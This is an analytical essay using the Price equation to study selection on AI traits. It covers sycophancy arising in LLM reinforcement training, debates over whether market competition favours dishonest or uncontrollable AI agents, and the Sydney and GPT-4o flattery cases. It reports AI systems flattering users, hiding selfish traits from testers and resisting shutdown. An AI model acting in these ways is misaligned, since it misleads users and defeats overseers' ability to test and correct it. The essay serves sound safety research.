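Group selection raises the same problem of reading causes into a split. The earlier split of the helpers' covariance into parts between and within pairs used the multilevel Price equation:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average covariance within groups

Here W and Z are a group's average fitness and average trait.

Suppose two firms each run four assistants, all used equally at first. The first firm has three honest assistants and the second has one. Use of each honest assistant stays the same and use of each dishonest one doubles, whichever firm runs it.

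| | Mean honesty | Average growth factor | Covariance within the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.1875 |
| Second firm | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.1875 |

Across all eight assistants, the covariance of growth and honesty is −0.25. Mean fitness is 1.5, so the honest share falls from 50 to 33.3 per cent. The covariance between the two firms' averages is −0.0625, and the average covariance within firms is −0.1875. The multilevel Price equation therefore assigns a quarter of the fall to selection between firms.

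But only an assistant's own honesty affects its growth. The second firm grows faster only because it has more dishonest assistants. If the two firms swapped assistants until each had two honest ones, the between-firm part would drop to zero, but the honest share of the market would still fall to 33.3 per cent. Okasha and Otsuka make the same point with an example based on one from the biologist George C. Williams. If fast deer survive better than slow ones, a herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer, even if speed does nothing for the herd as a whole.

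Contextual analysis handles this case better. It is a regression of fitness on both the individual's own trait and the average trait of its group:

w = c₀ + c₁z + c₂Z

For the two firms, w = 2 − z fits perfectly, so c₁ is −1 and c₂ is zero. Contextual analysis attributes the whole −0.25 to the assistants' own honesty and finds no group effect.

Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, show how the two methods are related when effects simply add up. They split the same covariance as follows:

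| Method | Individual part | Group part |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | c₁Var(z) | c₂Var(Z) |
| Multilevel Price equation | c₁[Var(z) − Var(Z)] | (c₁ + c₂)Var(Z) |

The multilevel Price equation moves c₁Var(Z) from the individual part to the group part. Here this term is −1 × 0.0625 = −0.0625, which is all of the supposed selection between firms.

Thies and Watson argue that contextual analysis and the multilevel Price equation disagree because they assume different causal models. In contextual analysis, an individual's trait has the same effect on its fitness in every group, and the group's average trait has a separate effect on every member. In the multilevel Price equation, an individual's trait matters only relative to the group's average. The group's average determines how well the group does as a whole, and the members compete for shares of the result.

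The second model fits some cases better. Suppose each firm has a fixed amount of computing capacity, which lets total use of its assistants grow by a factor of 1.5. Dishonest assistants attract more users and take up more of that capacity, so an assistant's growth factor is 1.5 − (z − Z). In the first firm, honest assistants grow by a factor of 1.25 and the dishonest one by 2.25. In the second firm, the honest one grows by a factor of 0.75 and the dishonest ones by 1.75. Both firms grow by a factor of 1.5, so their relative sizes stay the same. Biologists call this soft selection.

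| | Method | Individual part | Group part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth depends only on own honesty | Multilevel Price equation | −0.1875 | −0.0625 | −0.25 |
| | Contextual analysis | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Fixed capacity in each firm | Multilevel Price equation | −0.1875 | 0 | −0.1875 |
| | Contextual analysis | −0.25 | +0.0625 | −0.1875 |

When firms' capacity is fixed, the multilevel Price equation correctly shows no selection between firms. Contextual analysis shows a group effect in favour of honesty, but this does not mean that honest firms outgrow dishonest ones.

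The regression coefficient describes a real effect. An assistant grows faster if the other assistants in its firm are honest, because they leave it more capacity. For this reason some biologists count soft selection as group selection, though Thies and Watson report that most of those who have discussed the problem do not. The grouping also affects the whole market. The honest share falls to 37.5 per cent, but it would fall to 33.3 per cent if each firm had two honest assistants, because honest assistants lose less when most of them compete with each other. So which firm runs which assistant can matter even when the value for selection between firms is zero.

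Growth data alone aren't always enough to decide which method is appropriate. Thies and Watson discuss an example by Okasha in which the groups are organisms and the members are the two copies of a gene that each organism carries. Organisms with two A copies produce four successful eggs or sperm, those with one A and one B produce three, two of which carry A, and those with two B copies produce two. Each A copy therefore leaves two successors and each B copy one, whatever the other copy is.

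This is the same pattern as in the first pair of firms, where one type always grew twice as fast as the other. Contextual analysis again finds no group effect. But here the organisms differ in how well they reproduce, and A also takes more than its fair share within mixed organisms. Biologists regard these as two separate processes, and the multilevel Price equation detects both. A regression on numbers of successors would give the same result whether the members were assistants or gene copies, so choosing a method requires knowing how they reproduce or grow.

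Thies and Watson suggest an experiment for cases where that knowledge is missing. Among water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams, aggressive males get more matings, but females tend to leave patches where the males are aggressive. Researchers used contextual analysis to measure the group effect. To test whether that was the right method, Thies and Watson propose preventing the females from leaving. If a male's success then no longer depends on how aggressive the other males are, contextual analysis is the right method. If it still does, the males are competing for the same females, and the multilevel Price equation is more suitable.

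In a market, a firm's reputation might play the role of the departing females. A researcher could offer the assistants to new users without naming the firms and check whether an assistant's growth still depends on how honest the firm's other assistants are. If it does, the firm's assistants are probably competing for something inside the firm, such as capacity. Thies and Watson don't claim such experiments are always feasible, and they think both causal models are so contrived that neither may fit a given case.

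## A measured case: unrewarded traits in language-model training

Researchers can rerun the training of a language model with one cause changed, which they can't do with a market, and can measure every quantity in the Price equation along the way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) did this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* to study traits that change during training although nobody rewarded them.

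A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and writes an answer by drawing from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), it needs a base model, a reward function that scores answers, and a set of prompts. In each update, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Soubki and colleagues used versions of an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt.

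### Answers as a population

In this version of the Price equation, the population consists of possible answers (strictly, prompt-answer pairs). A trait is any number one can calculate for an answer, such as its length or how much it flatters the user. An answer's share of the population is its probability, and its fitness is its new probability divided by its old one. If an update raises an answer's probability from 2 to 3 per cent, its fitness is 1.5. The fitnesses average one, so the usual derivation applies.

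If a trait depends only on the text, the transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for traits measured inside the model, because an update can change the model's internal activity for the same text.

Fitness differs from reward here, because reward affects an answer's probability only through the training algorithm. The algorithm also changes the probabilities of answers the model never wrote during training, since all the probabilities depend on the same parameters.

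Suppose a reward function checks only whether answers are correct, and one update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and that of every wrong answer by two thirds (both numbers are invented).

| Kind of answer | Probability before | Fitness | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 0.300 | 1.50 | 0.450 |
| Correct and short | 0.100 | 1.50 | 0.150 |
| Wrong and long | 0.200 | 0.67 | 0.133 |
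| Wrong and short | 0.400 | 0.67 | 0.267 |

The share of long answers rises from 50 to 58.3 per cent because most of the correct answers happen to be long, even though the reward function ignores length. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". It occurs when a trait that the reward function doesn't explicitly target becomes more or less common because training shifts probability between answers.

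### Three experiments

The first experiment used a table of 512 prompts, with 16 possible answers each, instead of a language model. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and a yes-or-no trait that had no effect on the reward. Soubki and colleagues varied the trait's correlation with quality and its starting frequency, then ran 2,000 updates. The trait spread when its correlation with quality was positive and declined when it was negative, while the average reward followed the same path in every setting. With so few answers, they could calculate both sides of the Price equation exactly, and the two curves coincided.

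The second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, trained on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four options. Except in a control condition, every prompt included a hint, for example that another person had suggested option D. The hint was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on choosing the correct option. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, and the model answered each question eight times.

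The sycophancy test used 512 other questions, each in two versions whose hints recommended different wrong options. The score is how often the model picks a particular wrong option when the hint recommends it, minus how often it picks that option when the hint recommends the other wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

The models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other three conditions, hints had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price estimate of the total change, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

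Unlike the trait in the first experiment, copying hints can earn a reward. A model that guesses among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so it scores better by copying a hint that is right half the time, unless it can do better by itself. Answers could be at most 16 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room for arithmetic. In Sober's terms, training probably selected *for* copying hints, which did harm when the hints were wrong. Soubki and colleagues' definition of hitchhiking covers both cases, since it excludes only traits that the reward function explicitly targets.

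The third experiment tracked activity inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with about two billion parameters, while it learned to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. An answer's score for a feature was the feature's highest activation anywhere in that answer, and the researchers did not need to know what the feature represented.

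Fifteen of the 32,768 features were chosen before training. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers (about 0.26), five had the strongest negative correlations (about −0.38), and five had correlations near zero. Training consisted of three runs of 20 updates each. For the ten features in the first two groups, the estimated and measured changes per update correlated at 0.98, with a regression slope of 1.02.

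The transmission term was zero in this experiment by design. The researchers measured the features at layer 12, about halfway through the model, and trained only the layers after it. A model processes text one layer after another, so training the later layers could not change the activity that a given text produced at layer 12.

### Why the agreement is not a forecast

Nobody could have made these estimates before the updates. To calculate an answer's fitness, the researchers had to look up its probability in the model *after* the update. Write P for an answer's old probability, P′ for its new one and s for its trait score. Since fitness averages one, the covariance equals the average of fitness times trait minus the old average trait. The first of these is

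ΣP × (P′/P) × s = ΣP′s

The old probabilities cancel, leaving the new model's average trait. The Price estimate and the direct measurement therefore both estimate the same number from samples, and any disagreement would have come from too few samples or a mistake in the program. In the table experiment, for example, the final gap was as large as 0.024 with the smallest samples and at most 0.005 with 64 or more samples per update.

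The estimate becomes unreliable if the new model often gives answers that the old one rarely gave, because a few sampled answers then carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative as the sample. Between neighbouring updates in the third experiment, 512 answers had an effective sample size of at least 369. In a follow-up experiment that measured three updates at once, the first 512 answers had an effective sample size of only 6 to 12.

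Soubki and colleagues often call their estimates "predictions", a term that is easy to misread here, but they state that the equation is an accounting mechanism, not a way to forecast training. They add that forecasting would require a closure.

### What the starting correlations revealed

The correlation between a feature and the reward did carry predictive information, because the researchers calculated it once, before any training, when the feature could still have changed in either direction. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active, and features with a negative one generally became less active.

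The correlations predicted poorly how long the changes would last. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, but the share of correct answers in training kept rising after that. In the invented example, the share of long answers would keep rising until every answer was correct, ending at 75 per cent. The early plateau suggests that correctness alone did not determine which answers became more common. Extrapolating from the first few updates would have overestimated the change.

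The design also made the direction easier to predict. In the follow-up experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained every layer, so the features' response to a given text could also change. Ignoring signs, the transmission term was on average about 55 per cent as large as the measured change for the five positively correlated features and about 2 per cent as large for the five negatively correlated ones.

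One feature, number 27505, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reward before training, so its average activation should have risen. Instead, it fell over the first three updates in all three runs. The researchers checked this with new samples that required no reweighting.

| Run | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.097 | −0.143 | −0.046 |
| 2 | +0.106 | −0.157 | −0.051 |
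| 3 | +0.096 | −0.154 | −0.057 |

Training favoured answers in which the feature was active, as the correlation suggested. But it also weakened the feature's response to the same text, and that effect was larger. The Price equation is useful here as accounting because it separates the two effects, whereas someone who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that selection had worked against the feature. Freezing the early layers had prevented the feature's response to the same text from changing, but Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical in realistic training.

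A correlation near zero did not rule out selection either. Three of the five control features had a small negative selection term in all three follow-up runs, and sampling error would not explain its size.

### A fitness model for training

A forecast needs a rule that gives each answer's fitness before the update. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use an idealised one. They suppose that training finds the best compromise between earning a high reward and staying close to the base model. Each answer's probability is then multiplied by e^(βr), apart from a common factor, where r is its reward and β is the strength of training. For any one prompt, the change in the average trait is

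Cov(s, e^(βr))/E(e^(βr))

This is the selection term of the Price equation with a fitness model inserted. Everything in it comes from the base model's answers and their rewards, except β, which the trainer chooses. When β is small, the term is approximately β × Cov(s, r), so the covariance of trait and reward determines the direction of the change. That would explain why the starting correlations in the third experiment were informative.

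Shapira and colleagues tested the direction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models, which are trained to imitate human preferences. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

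The forecast could have failed, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of change when selection is strong. The test was still fairly easy, because the forecast concerned only that direction, and choosing the best of N answers doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't produce the kind of transmission effect that reversed the change in feature 27505.

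### What a real test would withhold

A forecaster should have access to the base model, samples of its answers with their rewards and trait scores, and the full training recipe, including the prompts, the learning rate and the number of updates. The forecaster would not see any later version of the model, and so would not have the probabilities needed to calculate fitness. Before training started, the forecaster would have to commit to a prediction of the trait level after, say, updates 5, 20 and 100.

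The test should also compare the forecast with simple baselines, such as assuming no change or extrapolating from the first step. It should include ordinary traits as well as those with the strongest correlations. Training should be able to change every layer, so that the forecast has to account for transmission too. Several runs would be needed to show how much of the error comes from chance.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, come close to this design. They begin with several models trained from the same base on different rewards. They score a small sample of answers with a new reward, then use the scores to work out a weighted combination of the existing models that should behave like a model trained on the new reward. They compare this combination with a model actually trained on that reward. When the new reward was a mixture of the old ones, the combination achieved most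 of the improvement in reward, often with errors about as large as the difference between two training runs. They also calculate a score in advance to judge which new rewards the method can handle. But the method needs a collection of trained models, and they have not tested whether it predicts unintended effects.

Other forecasts use the base model alone. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models that more often solve a problem within a fixed number of attempts before reinforcement learning generally still do so more often afterwards. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses a count from the base model to predict when learning will speed up. Both concern success at the rewarded task, which is probably easier to forecast than an unrewarded trait.

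### One form for many learning algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a much broader claim. He applies the equation to a model's parameters instead of its answers, and argues that most learning algorithms share the form

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the parameters. The force, f, is usually the slope of performance on the parameters, and the metric, M, determines how far a given force moves them in each direction. The bias, b, includes effects such as momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of earlier updates. The last term, ξ, is random noise. The product Mf corresponds to slope times variance in the Price equation, and b corresponds to the transmission term.

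Simple gradient descent, which moves the parameters straight up the slope of performance, uses the same M in every direction. Newton's method takes smaller steps where the slope changes quickly. Adam, a common algorithm for training neural networks, adds momentum and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, fits the original equation exactly. The hypotheses are the members of the population, their prior probabilities are their shares of it, and the fitness of each is how well it predicted the evidence compared with the average.

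Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis", and no algorithm could violate it, because b can include any change that the other terms leave out. We can use the law to classify algorithms by how they fill in the terms, which can be informative. For example, treating variance as the metric in both natural selection and CMA-ES, an algorithm that tests a population of candidate solutions, makes it easy to state how they differ. Strong natural selection uses up the variation it depends on and so slows itself down, whereas CMA-ES is designed to maintain enough variation to keep searching.

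The classification is looser for ordinary neural networks. A training run usually has one set of parameters, so there is no population variance to measure. Frank replaces the variance with whatever scaling the algorithm uses, so the formula has the same form, but the designer now chooses M.

Frank distinguishes describing a change from deducing the next state with a known rule. Only the deduction predicts anything, and the rule it uses comes from the particular algorithm and task. Soubki and colleagues trained their language models with Adam or a close variant, and Frank's scheme classifies both correctly. But with the same algorithm and settings, some models copied wrong hints and others ignored them, depending on how often the hints in training had been right.

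## What the market-selection argument about AI values assumes

Training shifts probability between the possible answers of one model. Markets similarly shift use between models, and some writers argue that this will favour AI systems with worse values. The assumptions behind this argument are much harder to test than those about a training run.

### Natural selection among AI agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023), by the director of the Center for AI Safety, was the first paper to make the argument at length. Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits on how to pursue them. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. Agents with looser limits have more options, so they generally perform better and spread. Companies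 also stop checking their agents' work after months without having to correct it, and those that resist the trend lose to their rivals.

Hendrycks relies on Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He concludes that natural selection will apply to AI because AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new versions from old ones, and some versions attract more users. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that AIs that no longer needed people would have little reason to cooperate with them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument more briefly.

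He cites the Price equation as formal support. He says Darwinian reasoning can apply outside biology because the equation contains no reference to genes, and that nothing has to reproduce because it requires only similarity between versions. He also writes that the equation formally justifies each of the three conditions. But his argument that selfish AIs would win is verbal, and he doesn't estimate the covariance that outcome would require.

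The three conditions for natural selection don't determine whether it raises or lowers honesty. The three assistants in the original example meet them, and their mean honesty fell. If the growth factors were reversed, with 1.4 for A and 1.0 for C, the assistants would still meet the conditions, but mean honesty would rise from 0.670 to 0.703. Hendrycks leaves out this question of direction when he concludes that, since basic conditions assure natural selection, "this leaves only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity".

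An appendix to his paper gives stricter conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must covary with how much information individuals leave behind, and it must be part of the cause of those differences. Successors must also keep the variation without built-in bias. These conditions are much closer to what one would need to forecast worsening values, and they are much harder to satisfy.

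### Competition and human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* without using the Price equation. They worry less about AI systems' goals than about how much influence people keep. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and participants. If AI takes over those roles, that dependence disappears. Companies that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and people who resist the pressure to automate "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

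The case about the economy is a verbal argument from competition. The case about culture is more openly Darwinian and treats ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. In the past, an idea that badly damaged the community holding it tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. Once AI systems can create, pass on and select ideas, a harmful idea can spread without a healthy human community to carry it. The multilevel Price equation can express this claim. Selection between communities used to work against harmful ideas, and the covariance term for that selection would shrink towards zero if an idea's spread stopped depending on how well its community did.

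The market-selection argument combines two processes that the Price equation separates. A company that hands decisions to AI because it fears its rivals reduces its own human oversight, and that change belongs in the transmission term. A company that loses customers to more automated rivals contributes to the selection term. If every company automated at the same pace, human oversight could disappear without any company displacing another.

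### Five premises

To conclude that market selection will erode the values of AI systems, one needs five premises.

| Premise | Place in the equation |
|---|---|
| AI systems in use differ in the relevant values | The variance of z |
| Those values slow growth, and do so causally | The sign and size of the slope β, plus a causal model |
| The disadvantage persists as market shares change | The fitness model for later periods |
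| Retraining and screening don't offset the loss | The size of the transmission term |
| The measured trait tracks the value people care about | The choice of z |

The Price equation would be just as true if all five were false, so evidence for them has to come from somewhere else.

Average values could also get worse without selection, as they did when all three developers retrained their assistants to flatter users. Someone needs the premises to conclude that selection caused the decline, or to predict that selection will cause one.

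### How much AI systems differ

Hendrycks expects AIs to vary a lot because individuals will adapt assistants to their own needs, armies and corporations will want agents for different purposes, and varied groups of AIs should make better decisions than identical ones. These reasons are plausible, but agents can differ a lot in skills and very little in honesty. Hundreds of products may also have similar values if they run on models from a few developers. In Hendrycks's own optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, one careful laboratory supplies most of the world's advanced AI.

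Suppose half of all use goes to assistants that score 0.8 for honesty and half to assistants that score 0.9. The variance in honesty is then 0.0025. With the slope and mean fitness of the original market, the selection term would be −0.580 × 0.0025/1.14, or −0.0013, compared with −0.037 in that market. Selection alone could not push the average below 0.8, because it only redistributes use among existing scores.

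According to Hendrycks, anyone who believes that selection on AI will be weak has to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different agents and that there won't be much competition. That is more than they need to show, because the selection term can be small even under fierce competition if either the slope or the variance is small. The speed of adaptation still matters, because small changes add up if a market goes through many rounds of selection in a year, but selection eventually uses up the variation unless something replaces it.

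The source of new variants therefore matters. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether new variants will come from copying errors, as in biology, or from designers. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so designers seem the more likely source. If so, the long-run trend depends less on which existing assistants succeed in the market than on how developers change the next ones, and that change appears in the transmission term.

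In a market with a few dominant firms, one firm can change the average honesty score without any change in market share. If a firm with 60 per cent of use lowers its assistant's score by 0.1, the average falls by 0.06. Such a market also provides weak evidence about selection, because an outage or a lawsuit can decide which firm grows.

### Whether good values slow growth

The best reason to expect a growth penalty for obeying the law is that an agent allowed to break it when that helps can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and more. It should therefore achieve its assigned goal at least as well. But growth in use also depends on whether people keep choosing the agent, and they may not want one that could get them into legal trouble.

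Hendrycks writes that traits such as being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and acquiring power and resources could help an AI spread. He also writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition". That doesn't follow if fitness means the number of successors. An assistant that resists being switched off may last longer, but if customers find this alarming, its developer will sell fewer copies and might drop the design. He accepts in an appendix that self-preservation can reduce fitness.

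In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks draws such extreme conclusions without a model, when biology and economics have so many. He wants to see a model with two simple assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. The second is that people can motivate AIs with principal-agent contracts, the kind employers use when they can't observe everything an employee does. If an AI shirked altogether, people might stop investing in it, which would select against shirking.

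Cowen is right that the human choices need modelling, but his assumptions don't determine the answer. An assistant that misleads people may also please them. Some evidence for this is that reward models sometimes gave higher scores to responses that agreed with a user's mistake.

Even a toy model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a share v of users check the answers they get, and this share is the same for every assistant. Among users who check, use of honest assistants grows by a factor of 1.3 and use of dishonest ones stays level. Among users who don't, honest assistants stay level and dishonest ones grow by a factor of 1.2. The growth factors are then

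honest: 1 + 0.3v

dishonest: 1.2 − 0.2v

Honest assistants grow faster than dishonest ones if v, the share of users who check the answers they get, is above 0.4. With the same assistants, honesty becomes less common if 30 per cent of users check and more common if 50 per cent do. The numbers are invented, but someone could survey real users to find out how many check.

#### Domesticated and wild selection

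Boudry and Friederich argue against the growth penalty with an example from farming and pet-keeping. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but then predicts selfishness as if selection had to be blind. They call AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release; GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

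They caution that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. So if AI systems are domesticated, selfishness is no longer the general expectation, and the question becomes what the people in charge select for.

Hendrycks argues that the people who choose between AI systems are under pressure themselves, so they choose what keeps them competitive instead of what is safest. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. This is a good answer to the objection that human control is enough, but it doesn't justify the prediction. If developers have to select whatever sells, the direction of selection depends on what customers and regulators reward.

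Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power to show that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although its critics predicted that competition would erode reactor safety. Hendrycks himself uses aviation as a model for regulating AI, and reports that US commercial aviation deaths fell by 95 per cent over twenty years.

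These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about AI, partly because plane crashes are widely reported, whereas a user may never discover that an assistant has misled them. Boudry and Friederich also concede that nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures such as loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in many ways. They grant that engineers understand reactors far better than the inside of a neural network, but reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes. However, they also mention that breeding sometimes made crops such as potatoes poisonous.

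It is also unclear how much safer flying became because dangerous airlines lost customers. Boudry and Friederich credit better physics, better engineering and regulation, which would make the same airline safer from one year to the next. Most of that improvement would belong in the Price equation's transmission term. Aviation may therefore be better evidence that improvement within firms can outweigh selection than evidence that the market selects for safety.

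#### The move to deep learning

Hendrycks sees a general trend in which competition for performance has led AI developers to give up transparency, modular design and mathematical guarantees. As a historical example, he compares two systems that play chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger and more versatile, but its decisions are harder to explain.

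The trend is real, but it doesn't show that transparency itself slowed growth. Deep learning won because it performed better, and it also happened to be opaque. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* performance and selection *of* opacity, much as dishonesty spread in the earlier market because it accompanied wide distribution. A transparent method that performed equally well could spread if opacity only accompanied performance, but not if customers or developers preferred opacity. The case also concerns transparency, which differs from honesty because an opaque system can still be honest.

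### Whether the disadvantage lasts

Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues, expect the pressure to continue until careful developers or human-run companies have mostly lost out. In the earlier example of two futures with the same first step, they in effect assume that growth factors stay constant rather than depend on frequency.

Hendrycks supports the expectation with the result from evolutionary game theory that a population of altruists is unstable, because a few selfish individuals can exploit the rest and spread. But this doesn't imply that everyone ends up selfish. In the market where honest assistants settled at 60 per cent, an entirely honest population would be unstable because a dishonest newcomer would have a growth factor of 1.1, while the honest assistants would have one of 0.9. An entirely dishonest population would also be unstable, because the first honest assistant would grow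 by a factor of 1.4.

Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger reason to expect the process to persist, because attempts to stop it also face competition. A rule that requires human oversight reduces profits, and the more it reduces them, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the rule, the economies where people have the least influence may become the most powerful. A regulator could therefore remove the growth penalty at home while competition from abroad still imposes it.

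*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did some jobs better than AI, the advantage of automated companies might level off before human influence disappeared.

The conditions of selection could also change in the other direction. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 article by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction, but Müller and colleagues are less confident that breeders will stay in control.

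The article's reason is that AI differs from farm animals, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in its announcement. Breeders have selected animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control their reproduction. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. Developers will probably select AI for cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control. Systems that are harder to control would then spread, even if every developer preferred controllable ones. This seems the best reply to the comparison with dogs, because it accepts that people do the selecting and still reaches a worrying conclusion. It assumes that, among the systems people choose from, the more capable ones tend to be less controllable, which researchers could test.

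Boudry and Friederich had already accepted that AIs could evolve into a grave danger if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time or money. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. His remaining disagreement with them is mostly that he thinks AI is further from the dangerous scenario than they suggest.

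In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin their answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle may well justify acting early, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right. Someone could support the same measures while thinking that selection on AI values is currently weak.

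In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but point out that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how evolvable a deployed system has become before deciding whether to control its replication or reshape selection. A forecaster could also use such an assessment to decide when to drop a growth rule estimated while people were still doing the selecting.

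### Retraining and screening

If retraining raised every assistant's honesty by 0.037, it would cancel the selection term in the original market. Anyone who predicts a decline in average honesty therefore has to explain why developers won't raise it by that much.

Hendrycks treats resemblance between versions as easy to establish, since any similarity between one version and the next will do. That may be enough to show that selection exists, but it doesn't show which way the average will move, because each version can closely resemble its predecessor and still be slightly more honest. His stricter conditions rule this out by requiring that variation be passed on without bias. But developers who retrain a model to be more honest introduce such a bias, so he needs a further argument that they will fail.

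Attempts to remove harmful traits from AI agents may fail for several reasons. An agent that understands how people are testing it can hide its selfish traits, so training against them may only teach it to hide them better. Companies may depend on an agent too heavily to withdraw it. Even if one developer removes a harmful trait, another can release an agent that still has it.

Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument about hiding is close to circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. Natural selection could produce the deception only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair objection to the claim that the trait originates in natural selection, but a trait can also arise during training, as happened with the models that learned to copy wrong hints. Screening could then miss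 it, and the average would get worse whether or not the process counts as Darwinian.

#### Copying a successful rival

Competition can affect the transmission term directly. Hendrycks mentions companies that copied TikTok by pushing addictive short clips onto their users, and he counts such imitation as part of the evolutionary process. Under the Price equation's definitions, a product that copies a rival's feature still descends from the company's own earlier version, so the change is transmission.

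Suppose two assistants have equal shares and honesty scores of 0.8 and 0.4. If the more honest one's use stays level and the other's grows by a factor of 1.2, mean honesty falls from 0.600 to 0.582 through selection. Now suppose instead that the more honest assistant's developer anticipates this and retrains it to a score of 0.6, after which both assistants grow equally. Mean honesty falls to 0.500, and the Price equation counts the whole fall as transmission, although competition caused it.

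Boudry and Friederich see such borrowing between companies as a reason to think AI evolution is less Darwinian than biological evolution. They are right, but borrowing still does harm if companies copy each other's worst ideas. In this example, imitation did more than five times as much damage as selection.

Economists use a similar split to study productivity. An industry can become more productive because its firms improve or because its more productive firms gain market share, and the split measures how much each contributed. The same calculation for AI values would need repeated honesty scores for many assistants, records of their use, and a list of which version replaced which. Without those data, a fall in average honesty could mean that assistants became less honest or that less honest assistants gained users.

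#### Two cases of correction

A single case can show that a process is possible. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Commercial developers now usually modify their products to prevent this.

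The case supports both sides. A trait spread between companies without anyone intending it, and the resulting models had no single parent, so it is hard to map parents to offspring as the Price equation requires. But developers also recognised the trait and suppressed it. Similarly, OpenAI's screening failed to stop a 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and the company withdrew the update after release.

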